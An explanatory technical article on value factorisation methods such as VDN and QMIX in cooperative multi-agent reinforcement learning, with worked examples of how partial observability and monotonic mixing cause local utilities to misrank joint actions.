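# Partial observability and misaligned value estimates in cooperative multi-agent value factorisation

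## Teams that act on local observations and learn a shared value

Value factorisation is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a common environment. The methods apply to cooperative problems, where the whole team receives one reward. During training, a neural network learns to predict how much reward the team will collect by combining separate scores, one for each agent. After training, each agent uses only its own score and takes the highest-scoring action. However, an agent usually observes only part of the situation, so its score for an action may not match that action's value to the team.

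The two best-known methods, VDN and QMIX, date from 2017 and 2018. Researchers still build on them. For example, *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) extends both with messages between the agents.

### A team with a narrow view

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced VDN and tested it on several small games, including Fetch. In Fetch, two agents start on one side of a maze, and items appear at a pickup point on the other. The team earns 3 points when either agent collects an item and 5 more when that agent brings it back to the drop point, after which the pickup becomes available again. Each agent has eight actions: step in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam that has no effect in this game, or stand still. It sees only two squares to either side and four squares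 ahead. The best plan is for the agents to alternate, with one arriving at the pickup point as the other reaches the drop point.

Fetch is an instance of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team that shares one reward while each member sees only part of the state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by these parts:

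- a set of N agents, two in Fetch;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation (in Fetch, where both agents stand, which way they face, what they carry and whether an item is waiting);
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice per agent makes up a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N);
- the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and the joint action;
- a reward R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
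- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, or a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends.

A single observation is often not enough for an agent to choose a good action. An agent halfway down a corridor may see the same floor and walls on the way out as on the way back, so it needs memory to know which way to go. In the model, each agent can therefore act on its local history h_i, the record of its own actions and observations up to the present step. The joint history h = (h_1, …, h_N) combines these records, but no agent has access to it during play. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

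Acting on local observations also makes the problem formally harder. If every agent could see the state, one could compute a single policy for the team in time polynomial in the size of the problem and give each agent its part. Finding the best set of local policies for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that computation time grows roughly doubly exponentially. Nobody expects a learning method to solve such problems exactly, and value factorisation is one way of seeking an approximate solution.

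### Joint values and the size of the table

The quantity that the team tries to learn is the joint value Q(h, a): the discounted reward it can expect if it takes joint action a after joint history h and then carries on with its policy. Spelled out,

Q(h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h) × [ R(s, a) + γ × (expected joint value at the next step) ].

The joint value sums over s because even the joint history of all the agents may not determine the state. It is therefore an average over the possible states, each weighted by its probability given that history.

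A learner does not know these probabilities and has to estimate Q from experience. The usual tool is the temporal-difference loss. After the team takes joint action a, receives reward r and arrives at joint history h′, the learner forms a target

y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q⁻(h′, a′)

and adjusts its network to reduce the squared error (y − Q(h, a))². The target rests partly on a real reward and partly on the learner's own estimate of what comes next, so errors in that estimate feed into later ones. Two devices keep the process stable. The learner stores past episodes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, and it computes the target with Q⁻, an older copy of the network that it refreshes only now and then.

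The maximum in the target takes a lot of computation when there are many agents, because N agents with k actions each have k^N joint actions. Fetch has only 8 × 8 = 64. Ten agents with the same eight actions have 8^10 = 1,073,741,824, and a table would need that many entries for every joint history, whereas ten separate lists of eight scores hold 80 numbers. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent could not use a joint table during execution, because looking up the best joint action requires the joint history and each agent has only its own.

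### Training together, acting apart

Value factorisation avoids both obstacles by separating training from execution. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use anything a simulator can provide, including the global state and every agent's observations, but the trained agents act only on their local histories. Amato traces the idea to planning methods for Dec-POMDPs and, before those, to 1950s team decision theory, and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

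Sunehag and colleagues explained in 2017 why two simpler approaches did not satisfy them. One treats the team as a single agent with a very large action set, and the other lets each agent learn independently from the team's reward. An independent learner in Fetch receives 5 points whenever its partner drops off an item, even when the partner is far outside its window. It cannot tell whether its own action, such as turning on the spot, earned the points. Sunehag and colleagues called these spurious rewards.

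The fully centralised learner had a "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful first, and the second agent then learns to do nothing because its exploration gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team's reward. Similarly, the weaker player in a two-player football team might find that its shots lead to fewer goals and stop shooting.

Their paper attributes both faults to partial observability. This clearly explains spurious rewards, which confuse an agent because it can't see its partner. It explains laziness less well, since the weaker footballer would stop shooting even with a view of the whole pitch. Across seven tasks, with ten runs of each, agents trained with a factored value did much better than centralised and independent learners. But in the single-corridor version of Fetch, factorisation alone still left one agent lazy, and the pair did better when they also shared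 network weights.

An agent that acts on its history needs a compact way to store it, because the history grows at every step and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. VDN and QMIX both use recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-length vector from one step to the next and update it with each new observation. The agent cannot use past information that this vector does not retain. The vector has 32 numbers in VDN and 64 in QMIX. QMIX also feeds in the agent's previous action, which the network could not otherwise infer because agents sometimes explore by acting at random during training.

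### Utilities, the mixer and the IGM condition

Each agent's network uses this summary to compute a utility Q_i(h_i, a_i) for each of its actions. A second network, the mixer, combines the utilities of the actions the agents took into an estimate of the joint value. Training compares only that estimate with the reward, so no agent receives its own target.

For this reason, a utility is a score for ranking actions, not a prediction of reward. If the mixer adds the utilities, raising all of agent 1's by 5 and lowering all of agent 2's by 5 changes neither the joint values nor the agents' choices of action. Two training runs can therefore end with quite different utilities but identical behaviour.

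For the ranking to be of any use, the agents' separate choices have to fit together. The condition that ensures this is individual-global-max, or IGM, which Amato credits to a 2019 paper by Son and others on a method called QTRAN. It requires that

argmax over a of Q(h, a) = ( argmax over a_1 of Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax over a_N of Q_N(h_N, a_N) ).

In words, if every agent takes the action with its highest utility, the result is the joint action with the highest joint value. Ideally this holds at every joint history, or at least at those the team reaches. Where it holds, agents can choose actions independently and still maximise the joint value, and finding the maximum in the temporal-difference target takes N searches over k actions each instead of one search over k^N joint actions.

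IGM requires the agents' utilities to be consistent with the learned joint value, but it does not make that value accurate. A team can satisfy IGM perfectly and still agree, without communicating, on a bad joint action.

### Adding utilities: VDN

VDN, short for value decomposition networks, has the simplest possible mixer:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N).

A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so IGM holds. Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with a case in which the reward splits into one part per agent, each depending only on that agent's observation and action. The team's expected return then splits exactly into two terms, one for each part of the reward. Both terms still depend on the full state and both agents' actions, since a partner blocking the corridor delays an agent's own delivery. VDN approximates each term with a function of one agent's local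 history, and the quality of the approximation depends on how much that history reveals about the full state and the other agent's actions.

The factorisation worked rather well in Fetch. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two agents' learned utilities over time, each rose mainly before its own agent's pickups and deliveries, although the environment never indicated which agent had earned a reward.

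Summing the agents' values is restrictive even when nothing is hidden from the agents. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks one of two payoff tables. The first gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do next. The second gives 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. In the second table, agent 2's switch from A to B adds 1 point when agent 1 plays A and 7 points when agent 1 plays B. A sum cannot represent this, because it gives the switch the same value in both cases. VDN estimated the 8 as 6.51, so the team chose the first table and received 7. QMIX learned the value 8.00, and the team received 8. Both agents observed the full state, so VDN's lower reward came entirely from the form of its mixer.

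### Monotonic mixing: QMIX

QMIX replaces the sum with any function f of the utilities that never falls when one of them rises:

∂Q / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This is monotonic mixing, and it is enough for IGM. Let â_i be the action with agent i's highest utility, and take any joint action a. Raising the utilities to their maxima one agent at a time gives

f( Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2), …, Q_N(a_N) )

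≤ f( Q_1(â_1), Q_2(a_2), …, Q_N(a_N) )

≤ … ≤ f( Q_1(â_1), Q_2(â_2), …, Q_N(â_N) ).

No joint action has a higher value than the one that combines each agent's own best action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states IGM as an equivalence: a joint action is among the best exactly when each agent's part is among that agent's best. Ties can break this equivalence in one direction. If the joint value does not depend on an agent's value, so that the derivative is zero, all of that agent's actions are equally good for the joint value, and a joint action can be among the best even when that agent's part is not among its own best. The agents' own best actions still form one of the best joint actions, which is all that execution needs.

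The mixer in QMIX is a small network with one hidden layer. With q standing for the list of utilities, it computes

Q(h, s, a) = |W_2(s)| · ELU( |W_1(s)| · q + c_1(s) ) + c_2(s).

ELU is a standard activation function that always increases with its input. The network takes the absolute values of the weights W_1 and W_2, which multiply the utilities, so a higher utility can never lower the result. The offsets c_1 and c_2 may have either sign, since adding a constant does not affect the direction of change.

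Unlike the weights of an ordinary network, those of the QMIX mixer depend on the global state s. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the state as input and output the weights. For two agents and the 32 hidden units that Rashid and colleagues used, the first hypernetwork outputs 64 numbers, whose absolute values form a 2-by-32 weight matrix. The mixer can therefore give agent 1's utility a large weight in one state and almost none in another.

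Passing the state through the hypernetworks lets it affect the joint value in any way, while the utilities stay under the monotonic constraint. If the state were fed directly into the mixer alongside the utilities, the joint value could only rise as each state variable rose, which makes no sense for a variable such as a map coordinate. A later section discusses whether it is sound to train on a state that the agents will never see.

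If every weight is fixed at one and the hidden layer is removed, the formula reduces to VDN's sum, which *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a special case of QMIX. Monotonic mixing cannot exactly represent a joint value in which one agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. Later methods try to remove this restriction with richer mixers.

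### One training step

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, gives the full procedure. After each episode, the program draws 32 episodes from a buffer of the latest 5,000, runs through them from start to finish and updates all the networks once. The example below covers a single time step in the game Fetch. It uses invented numbers and omits the mixer's hidden layer to keep the arithmetic short. At this step, agent 1 picks up an item, so r = 3.

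1. Each agent's recurrent network takes in its latest observation and previous action, updates its summary and outputs eight utilities. The program keeps the utilities of the actions that the agents actually took, say Q_1 = 2.0 and Q_2 = 1.0.
2. The hypernetworks read the state and output −1.5 and 0.5 as weights and 0.2 as the offset. After the absolute value the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the joint value is 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 3.7.
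3. The older copies of the networks process the next observations and the next state. Each agent's highest utility goes into the mixer, which returns, say, 3.6. With γ = 0.99 the target is y = 3 + 0.99 × 3.6 = 6.564.
4. The error is 6.564 − 3.7 = 2.864, and the loss is its square, about 8.2.
5. The gradient of the loss is −2 × 2.864 × 1.5 = −8.592 with respect to Q_1 and −2 × 2.864 × 0.5 = −2.864 with respect to Q_2. Training moves against the gradient, so both utilities go up, and the push on agent 1 is three times as strong. From there the gradient runs back through each agent's recurrent network to earlier steps, and also into the hypernetworks, which adjust the weights themselves.

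In VDN both weights would be 1, so the two agents would receive equal gradients. The mixer and the hypernetworks are used only during training. Afterwards, each agent keeps its recurrent network and takes the action with the highest utility at every step.

Agent 2 may have been at the far end of the maze when its partner picked up the item, but its utility for the action it was taking still rises, so factorisation weakens the spurious reward without eliminating it. A well-trained mixer can reduce the effect by giving agent 2 a small weight in that state, because the hypernetworks receive both agents' positions, but it cannot make the weight negative. Rashid and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this constraint matters when an agent cannot tell from its own observations which state it is in, because a monotonic mixer cannot represent the correct joint value if the agent's utilities rank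 two actions in the wrong order for the true state.

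## What it means for local value estimates to be misaligned

Papers on value factorisation use words such as "misalignment" and "discrepancy" for several different faults. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, use "discrepancy" for a numerical gap between the joint value and the sum of the agents' utilities. Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a factorisation "lossy" if in some state the agents' greedy actions, meaning those with the highest utilities, differ from the best joint action. A large numerical gap may change no action at all, while a wrong greedy action costs the team reward. It helps to separate four kinds of error:

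| Kind of error | What is wrong | Actions at that step | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset or scale | The utilities do not add up to the joint value, but every greedy action is right | Right | Wrong if the mixer cannot make up the difference |
| Ranking | An agent's greedy action is not part of the best joint action, although its history is enough to choose correctly | Wrong | Usually wrong |
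| Missing information | Aliased states, which produce the same local history, call for different actions | Wrong in some states | Wrong with some mixers |
| Unused information | The local history would settle the state, but the network has not learned to extract it | Wrong in some states | Wrong with some mixers |

Here, "right" and "wrong" refer to the return the team would actually receive. VDN and QMIX always satisfy IGM with respect to their own learned joint value, so comparing the utilities with that value cannot reveal a ranking error.

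### Offset and scale errors

Suppose two agents each see a light that is randomly red or green, and neither can see the other's light. Each can press a button or leave it alone. The team earns 4 points if the lights match, whatever the agents do, plus 1 point for each press. Both agents should always press, which earns 6 points when the lights match and 2 when they differ.

Utilities of 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing give the right actions, but they add up to 2 in both situations. No other utilities can produce the required sums, which are 4 for red-red and green-green and 0 for the two mixed pairs. Each agent contributes one number for red and another for green. Adding the two matching sums uses each of these four numbers once, and so does adding the two mixed sums. The two totals must therefore be equal, but the required totals are 8 and 0.

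Son and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to partial observability. If both agents saw both lights, either one could add the 4 points to all its utilities whenever the lights matched. QTRAN uses an extra network to supply the difference, as a later section explains. QMIX can also supply it, because its mixer's offset depends on the state.

VDN has no such offset. If it learns from random play, its best fit spreads the average bonus of 2 points over the two agents, and it estimates two presses at 4 whether or not the lights match. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous step is 1.98 too low before matching lights and 1.98 too high before differing ones. These errors cancel on average if matching and differing lights are equally likely whatever the team did before.

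The errors did not cancel in the two-step game from the previous section. In the estimates that Rashid and colleagues report, VDN still ranked the correct joint action highest in the better table, so it would have played that table perfectly. But at the first step it undervalued going there, at about 6.35 against 6.94 for the other table, and so chose the worse table even though both agents saw the full state.

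### Ranking errors

Son and colleagues built a one-step game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team receives 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. The agents have nothing to observe, so they are not missing any information. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, neither VDN's agents nor QMIX's preferred A, so both teams would earn 0.

Average payoffs explain VDN's choice. With a partner who acts at random, A earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 and B earns (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. A sum of utilities can only reflect these averages, so VDN ranks A last. Without the third action, C, A would average −2 and B −6, and VDN would find the best pair.

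A ranking error usually makes the targets less accurate too. QMIX's highest estimate in this game was about 0.03. If an earlier step led into this game, the target for that step would be almost 8 points too low.

Such errors are common in small games. Son and colleagues also tested QMIX and VDN on 310 random three-by-three payoff tables. From the outcomes they report, QMIX missed the best joint action in at least 182 and VDN in at least 191. However, agents can still find the best joint action when the mixer cannot represent the table. Rashid and colleagues describe a game with a payoff of 2 if both agents choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. No monotonic mixer fits all four payoffs, but QMIX still learned the best pair of actions and its value.

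Ties can cause the same problem. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Bhati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team loses a point if they choose differently. If each agent assigns the same utility to both actions, neither ranks a bad action above a good one, but agents that break ties at random will choose differently half the time.

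*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) considers two agents that each repair a component or do nothing. According to its analysis, VDN and QMIX rank the joint actions the same way in a series system, which needs both components to work, and in a parallel system, which needs only one. If a second repair is worth its cost in the series system but not in the parallel one, that ranking must be wrong for one of the two systems.

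*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) goes further and claims that greedy actions can fail even when value decomposition represents the joint value exactly. Such a failure can't occur when the joint value is a sum of the agents' utilities, because a sum always satisfies IGM. The proof instead uses a coordination graph, which adds a term that depends on both agents' actions. Agents that maximise their separate utilities ignore that term. The result therefore doesn't apply to VDN or QMIX.

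### Missing information

Suppose that a prize is in the left box 60% of the time and in the right box otherwise. Agent 1 opens one box, and the team receives 10 if the prize is inside. Only Agent 2 can see the prize, but it cannot communicate and its actions have no effect. Agent 1 should open the left box, which earns 6 on average, although it would earn 10 if it knew where the prize was. Because Agent 1 cannot tell the two states apart, it ranks the boxes the same way in both, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

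The team has the information that agent 1 lacks. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a class of problems, decentralised Markov decision processes, in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state, even if no single agent's observation does.

The effect on the targets depends on the mixer. When the prize is on the left, QMIX can correctly assign 10 to the left box and 0 to the right. When the prize is on the right, the true values are reversed, but agent 1's utilities still rank left first. A monotonic mixer cannot reverse that ranking, so its best fit gives both boxes the same value, which is 5 if agent 1 explores at random. The estimated value of greedy play is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, although greedy play earns 6 on average. At an earlier step, ignoring discounting, the team would turn down a guaranteed reward of 7 to play this game.

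VDN does better here. Its sum cannot link agent 1's choice to the position of the prize, so it assigns the left box a value of 6 in both states. QMIX's error also shrinks as exploration falls. If agent 1 opens the left box 95% of the time, its estimate drops from 8 to 6.2.

A more expressive mixer would not solve the problem, because IGM itself requires agent 1's preferred box to be the best one at every joint history. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019) drew a similar conclusion for many tasks with partial observability and random dynamics, and proposed that agents send messages instead.

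More accurate values would not be enough either. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) shows this for policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In its example, an agent that cannot see part of the state earns 2/3 on average by choosing its two actions with equal probability, while a different mix earns 10/13. The gradient at equal probabilities is nevertheless zero, even when the learner computes it from exact values for the full state. The learner has to average those values over hidden states that look the same to the agent, and the average does not show which way to change the probabilities.

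Hong and colleagues prove that missing information can make a factorisation lossy. They point out that IGM would require two states with the same local histories to have the same best joint action. They call this "impossible in practical applications", which is too strong. If two states differ only in the position of a distant enemy, the best joint action may well be the same, and the shared histories do harm only when the best joint actions differ.

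The same paper argues that these errors accumulate, because each target includes the estimate for the next step. If e_i is the new error at step i, the total error at step t is

e_t + γ e_(t+1) + γ² e_(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1 at each of 50 steps adds up to 39.5. Errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, so errors do not always accumulate like this.

To keep this error out of the targets, Hong and colleagues first trained agents that could see the global state, then trained agents with local observations to imitate them. They tested the method on six battles from SMAC, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in the video game StarCraft II. They reduced each unit's sight range to zero, so that an agent knew only its own attributes and available actions. QMIX won 47.8% of battles on average without the imitation stage and 68.9% with it. The agents saw equally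 little during play in both cases, so a lack of information at that stage cannot explain the difference. Better targets are a plausible reason, but imitation also changes how the agents learn in other ways. The advantage was smaller when the agents could see further.

### Unused information

Suppose instead that agent 1 passed a sign three steps earlier that showed where the prize was, so its local history now includes the prize's location. If its recurrent network has not kept that information in its summary of the history, agent 1 will still open the left box every time and earn 6 instead of 10. The targets can be wrong in the same way as before.

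The agent behaves as it would if information were missing, but the remedy is different. Longer training, a larger memory or an additional training signal could recover the lost 4 points, but none of these would help an agent that never saw a sign. Comparing agent 1's full histories in the two states distinguishes the two cases. Information is missing if identical histories occur in both states, whereas the network is failing to use its information if the histories always identify the state.

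Some agents' networks cannot use the history. Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on a predator-prey game in which each agent sees a five-by-five area, and they used networks without memory because they judged history "not very important in this task". With such a network, an agent that saw the prey one step ago but no longer sees it cannot use the earlier observation.

Poor performance alone does not show which problem an agent has. Hong and colleagues had agents with a sight range of zero imitate a strategy learned with a range of nine, and concluded from their errors that the strategy relied on information beyond the shorter range. This conclusion is probably right, but a network that failed to extract clues from its history would also imitate badly.

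### What a utility represents

Researchers disagree about whether an offset is an error, because they disagree about what a utility is. On one view, a utility is an agent's partial estimate of value, and the estimates have to agree in size with the joint value. Sunehag and colleagues used this view to motivate VDN, treating each utility as an approximate share of the team's return, but they did not require the utilities to be correct values for any particular reward.

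Baisero and colleagues hold that a utility "merely represents an ordering over actions", and they do not expect even a well-trained utility to approximate a return. Rashid and colleagues had already written in 2018 that VDN's local functions are, strictly speaking, utilities, because they do not by themselves estimate an expected return. For simplicity, Rashid and colleagues still called them value functions.

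These views differ on the game with the two lights. If utilities are partial estimates of value, utilities that sum to 2 when the team will earn 6 are 4 points short and need correcting. If they only rank actions, nothing is wrong with them, and the joint value lacks a term that does not depend on the actions. The second view correctly predicts that both agents will press. The first view does not determine how to divide the missing 4 points, since giving them all to one agent or 2 to each would produce the same joint value and the same actions.

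Accurate local estimates of the team's return would make VDN's sum worse. An agent trained by independent Q-learning estimates a return. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its value averages over its teammates' actions and histories during training. In the game with the lights, if both agents always press, each would correctly estimate an average team return of 4. Adding the two estimates gives 8, which counts the reward twice.

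QTRAN's results on the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 also support the ordering view. Its utilities for A and B summed to 6.13, about 18 points above that pair's payoff of −12, but both agents correctly preferred A. The error did not affect QTRAN's targets either, because QTRAN computes them with a separate joint network.

The ordering view needs two qualifications. First, the size of a utility matters during training if the mixer cannot adjust for it. Doubling all the utilities in VDN leaves every agent's greedy action unchanged but doubles the estimated joint value. Second, IGM requires less than a full ordering. Baisero and colleagues express it through advantages, where an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action. IGM holds exactly when the joint actions with zero joint advantage are those in which every agent's advantage is zero. This determines only which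 actions come first, whereas monotonic mixing also constrains the order of the rest.

Utilities can come close to real shares of the return in some problems. *Locality Matters* (2021) considers rewards that split into one part per agent, in settings where agents affect each other less the further apart they are. In these settings, a function of an agent's neighbourhood can approximate that agent's part of the return well. But training on the team's reward alone does not force utilities to take this form, so a difference in size between a utility and the agent's share of the return is not evidence of a fault unless it affects a target or an action.

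### Problems that resemble misalignment

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists partial observability, credit assignment and non-stationarity as separate challenges. They are easy to confuse in practice because each can make an agent rank its actions poorly. The prize game is a useful comparison because its only fault is missing information, as agent 1 cannot see the prize.

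Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. It is the cause of the error if giving each agent a measure of its own action's contribution during training removes the error. One such measure is the difference reward, the effect of an agent's action on the team's reward, although Sunehag and colleagues note that it can be impractical because it requires knowledge of the state. In the prize game, all the credit belongs to agent 1, and giving it that information would not help it find the prize.

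One cause of ranking errors is relative overgeneralisation, where an agent prefers an action that is safe whatever its teammates do, even though another is better if everyone coordinates. One test is to fix the teammates' actions to their parts of the best joint action and retrain the agent. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, an agent whose partner always plays A soon learns to play A as well. In the prize game, fixing agent 2's action makes no difference.

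Both problems can be present at once. In Son and colleagues' predator-prey game, the team earned 1 point when at least two predators caught the prey together and received a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The predators' observations did not include their teammates' positions, so some of this avoidance may have been reasonable. But agents trained with one version of QTRAN learned to cooperate using the same observations, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

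The lazy agent described in the previous section leaves the work to its teammate. If the two agents have the same kind of body and observations, one can copy the active agent's network into the idle one. If the idle agent then starts to contribute, its observations already contained enough information for it to do so. Sharing weights during training has a similar effect to copying the network, and Sunehag and colleagues add a label for each agent's role when the task needs specialists.

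Non-stationarity means that the value of an agent's action keeps changing because its teammates are still learning. One can test for it by freezing the teammates' current policies and continuing to train the agent. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains, the agent then faces a single-agent problem with partial observability, whose hidden state includes its teammates' histories. Errors due to non-stationarity should fade as the agent learns. In the prize game, agent 1 would still earn 6, however long its partner's policy stayed fixed.

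## States an agent cannot tell apart

In the prize game of the previous section, agent 1 lost reward because it could not see the prize, and a better mixer would not have helped. Often a team loses reward both because its agents see too little and because it has learned poor utilities. *Information loss* is the gap between the best return with full information and the best return when each agent acts only on its own local history. *Factorisation loss* is the gap between that second return and the return the team gets by acting on its learned utilities. In a small enough game, one can calculate both by hand.

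### One ranking for two states

Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *PAC*, describe a game with two agents and two equally likely states. Each agent chooses A, B or C, and the team receives one of these payoffs:

| Agent 1 plays | State 1, agent 2 plays A | B | C | State 2, agent 2 plays A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

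Below, (B, A) means that agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A. The best joint action is (A, A) in state 1 and (B, A) in state 2, so only agent 1 has to change its action between the two states. But agent 1 makes the same observation in both. Playing the game repeatedly would not help it, because either state is equally likely to come next.

Agent 2 can tell the states apart, although the paper does not say so explicitly. In one trained team, its utilities for A, B and C were 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 in state 1, and 0.0, 0.5 and 0.5 in state 2. Its network could not have produced different outputs from identical inputs. This matters for judging the methods because, if neither agent knew the state, the team could average at most (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

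Agent 1 has one local history, h_1, and therefore one list of utilities for both states. Suppose that it ranks A at least as high as B. Under monotonic mixing, replacing B with A can then never lower the joint value:

Q_1(h_1, A) ≥ Q_1(h_1, B) implies Q(h, s, (A, b)) ≥ Q(h, s, (B, b))

for both states s and every action b of agent 2. The true payoffs break this rule. When agent 2 plays A, agent 1's A is better than B by 6 points in state 1 and worse by 6 points in state 2. If agent 1 ranks B first instead, the mixer is wrong about state 1. As in the prize game, QMIX's mixer cannot reverse the ranking, even though it receives the state.

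### What the team can earn and what it learned

With full information, the team earns 4 in both states. Without it, agent 1 has to commit to one action, and agent 2 can choose the best reply in each state:

- If agent 1 plays A, agent 2 replies with A in state 1 and with B or C in state 2. The team earns 4 and 0, or 2 on average.
- If agent 1 plays B, the team earns 0 and 4, again 2 on average.
- If agent 1 plays C, the team earns 0 in both states.

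Agent 1 cannot raise the average by choosing at random, because agent 2 would then face a mixture of actions and could do no better than when it knows which action agent 1 will take. The best decentralised policy therefore earns 2, and the information loss is 4 − 2 = 2.

In the results that Zhou and colleagues print for QMIX, agent 1's utilities are −0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and −2.6 for C. Agent 2 ranks A first in both states. The team therefore plays (B, A) every time:

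| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents know the state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best decentralised policy | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| QMIX, from its printed utilities | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX, from its printed utilities | 4 | 0 | 2 |

QMIX has a factorisation loss of 2 − 1 = 1. Agent 2, which knows the state, causes this loss. Given that agent 1 always plays B, agent 2 should play B or C in state 1 and earn 0 instead of −2.

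Fitting the mixer to the payoffs shows how agent 1's ignorance of the state misleads agent 2. Assume that training samples every joint action equally often, and that agent 1 ranks A first, B second and C third. In state 1, the closest monotonic table gives 4 to (A, A) and −1 to everything else. In state 2, the mixer's estimate for (A, A) must be at least as high as its estimate for (B, A). Their payoffs are −2 and 4, so the closest fit gives both 1. It correctly gives (A, B) and (A, C) 0. Agent 2 compares 1 with 0 and plays A, and the team receives −2. No other ranking for agent 1 gives a smaller total error, except the mirror image in which it ranks B first. QMIX's training arrived at roughly that mirror image, and it also earns 1.

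Besides the hidden information, agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 does even within one state, so a monotonic mixer could not represent either table exactly. But if agent 1 saw the state, the team would still earn 4, because the closest monotonic fit in each state would give 4 to the best joint action and −1 to the rest.

### Weighted QMIX

QMIX counts the squared error of every sampled joint action equally. In 2020, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Weighted QMIX*, argued that this can produce the wrong greedy actions, because small errors on many poor joint actions can outweigh a large error on the best one. Their method minimises

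w × (Q(h, s, a) − y)²

summed over the sampled steps, where y is the training target. In the optimistic version, the weight w is 1 if the mixer's estimate is below the target and a smaller constant α otherwise. This favours joint actions that the mixer underestimates, since one of them may be the best. The central version gives full weight only to joint actions that appear to be the best. In both versions, the target comes from a second network with no monotonic constraint, which evaluates the joint action that the agents' utilities select.

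A variant of the previous section's game shows why the weights matter. It keeps the payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 but adds a fourth action, D, with the same payoffs as B and C. If both agents rank A first, the closest monotonic fit gives 8 to (A, A) and −4.8 to the other 15 joint actions, for a total squared error of 518. If both rank A last, the error is only 343, so equal weights favour the ranking that leads the agents to miss the payoff of 8. Rashid and colleagues use the original three-action game as their example, but the argument does not hold there. A fit with 8 for (A, A) and −6 elsewhere has an error of 288, against 400 for the fit they report. QMIX's failure on that game must therefore be partly due to where its training converged.

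Rashid and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, both weightings recover the best joint action for any joint value. The proof assumes that every agent observes the full state.

In the two-state game, Weighted QMIX gave agent 1 a utility of 1.0 for A and 0.0 for B and C. Agent 2 played A in state 1 and was indifferent between B and C in state 2. The team therefore earned 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the best any decentralised policy can do.

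Zhou and colleagues nevertheless count this result as a failure because the weighting improves the estimates in state 1 but worsens them in state 2. The printed tables support their claim about the errors. In state 2, the squared errors add up to 36.3 for Weighted QMIX and 19.7 for QMIX. Over both states, the totals are 54.3 and 51.4, so Weighted QMIX has a slightly larger total error but earns twice the reward.

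Most of the error in state 2 comes from one joint action, (B, A), which Weighted QMIX values at −1.6 instead of 4. A team whose agent 1 always plays A never receives this payoff. Some error of this kind is also unavoidable. For agent 2 to play B in state 2, a joint value that satisfies IGM must be at least as high for (A, B) as for (B, A), although their payoffs are 0 and 4. Estimating both at 2 minimises the squared error, which is still 8 for these two joint actions.

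For the joint actions that the team plays, Weighted QMIX estimates values of 4.0 and 0.1, almost exactly the payoffs of 4 and 0. QMIX estimates 1.1 and 1.4 for the joint actions played under its own policy, but the payoffs are −2 and 4. Of QMIX's estimates, only these two would enter its training targets at an earlier step.

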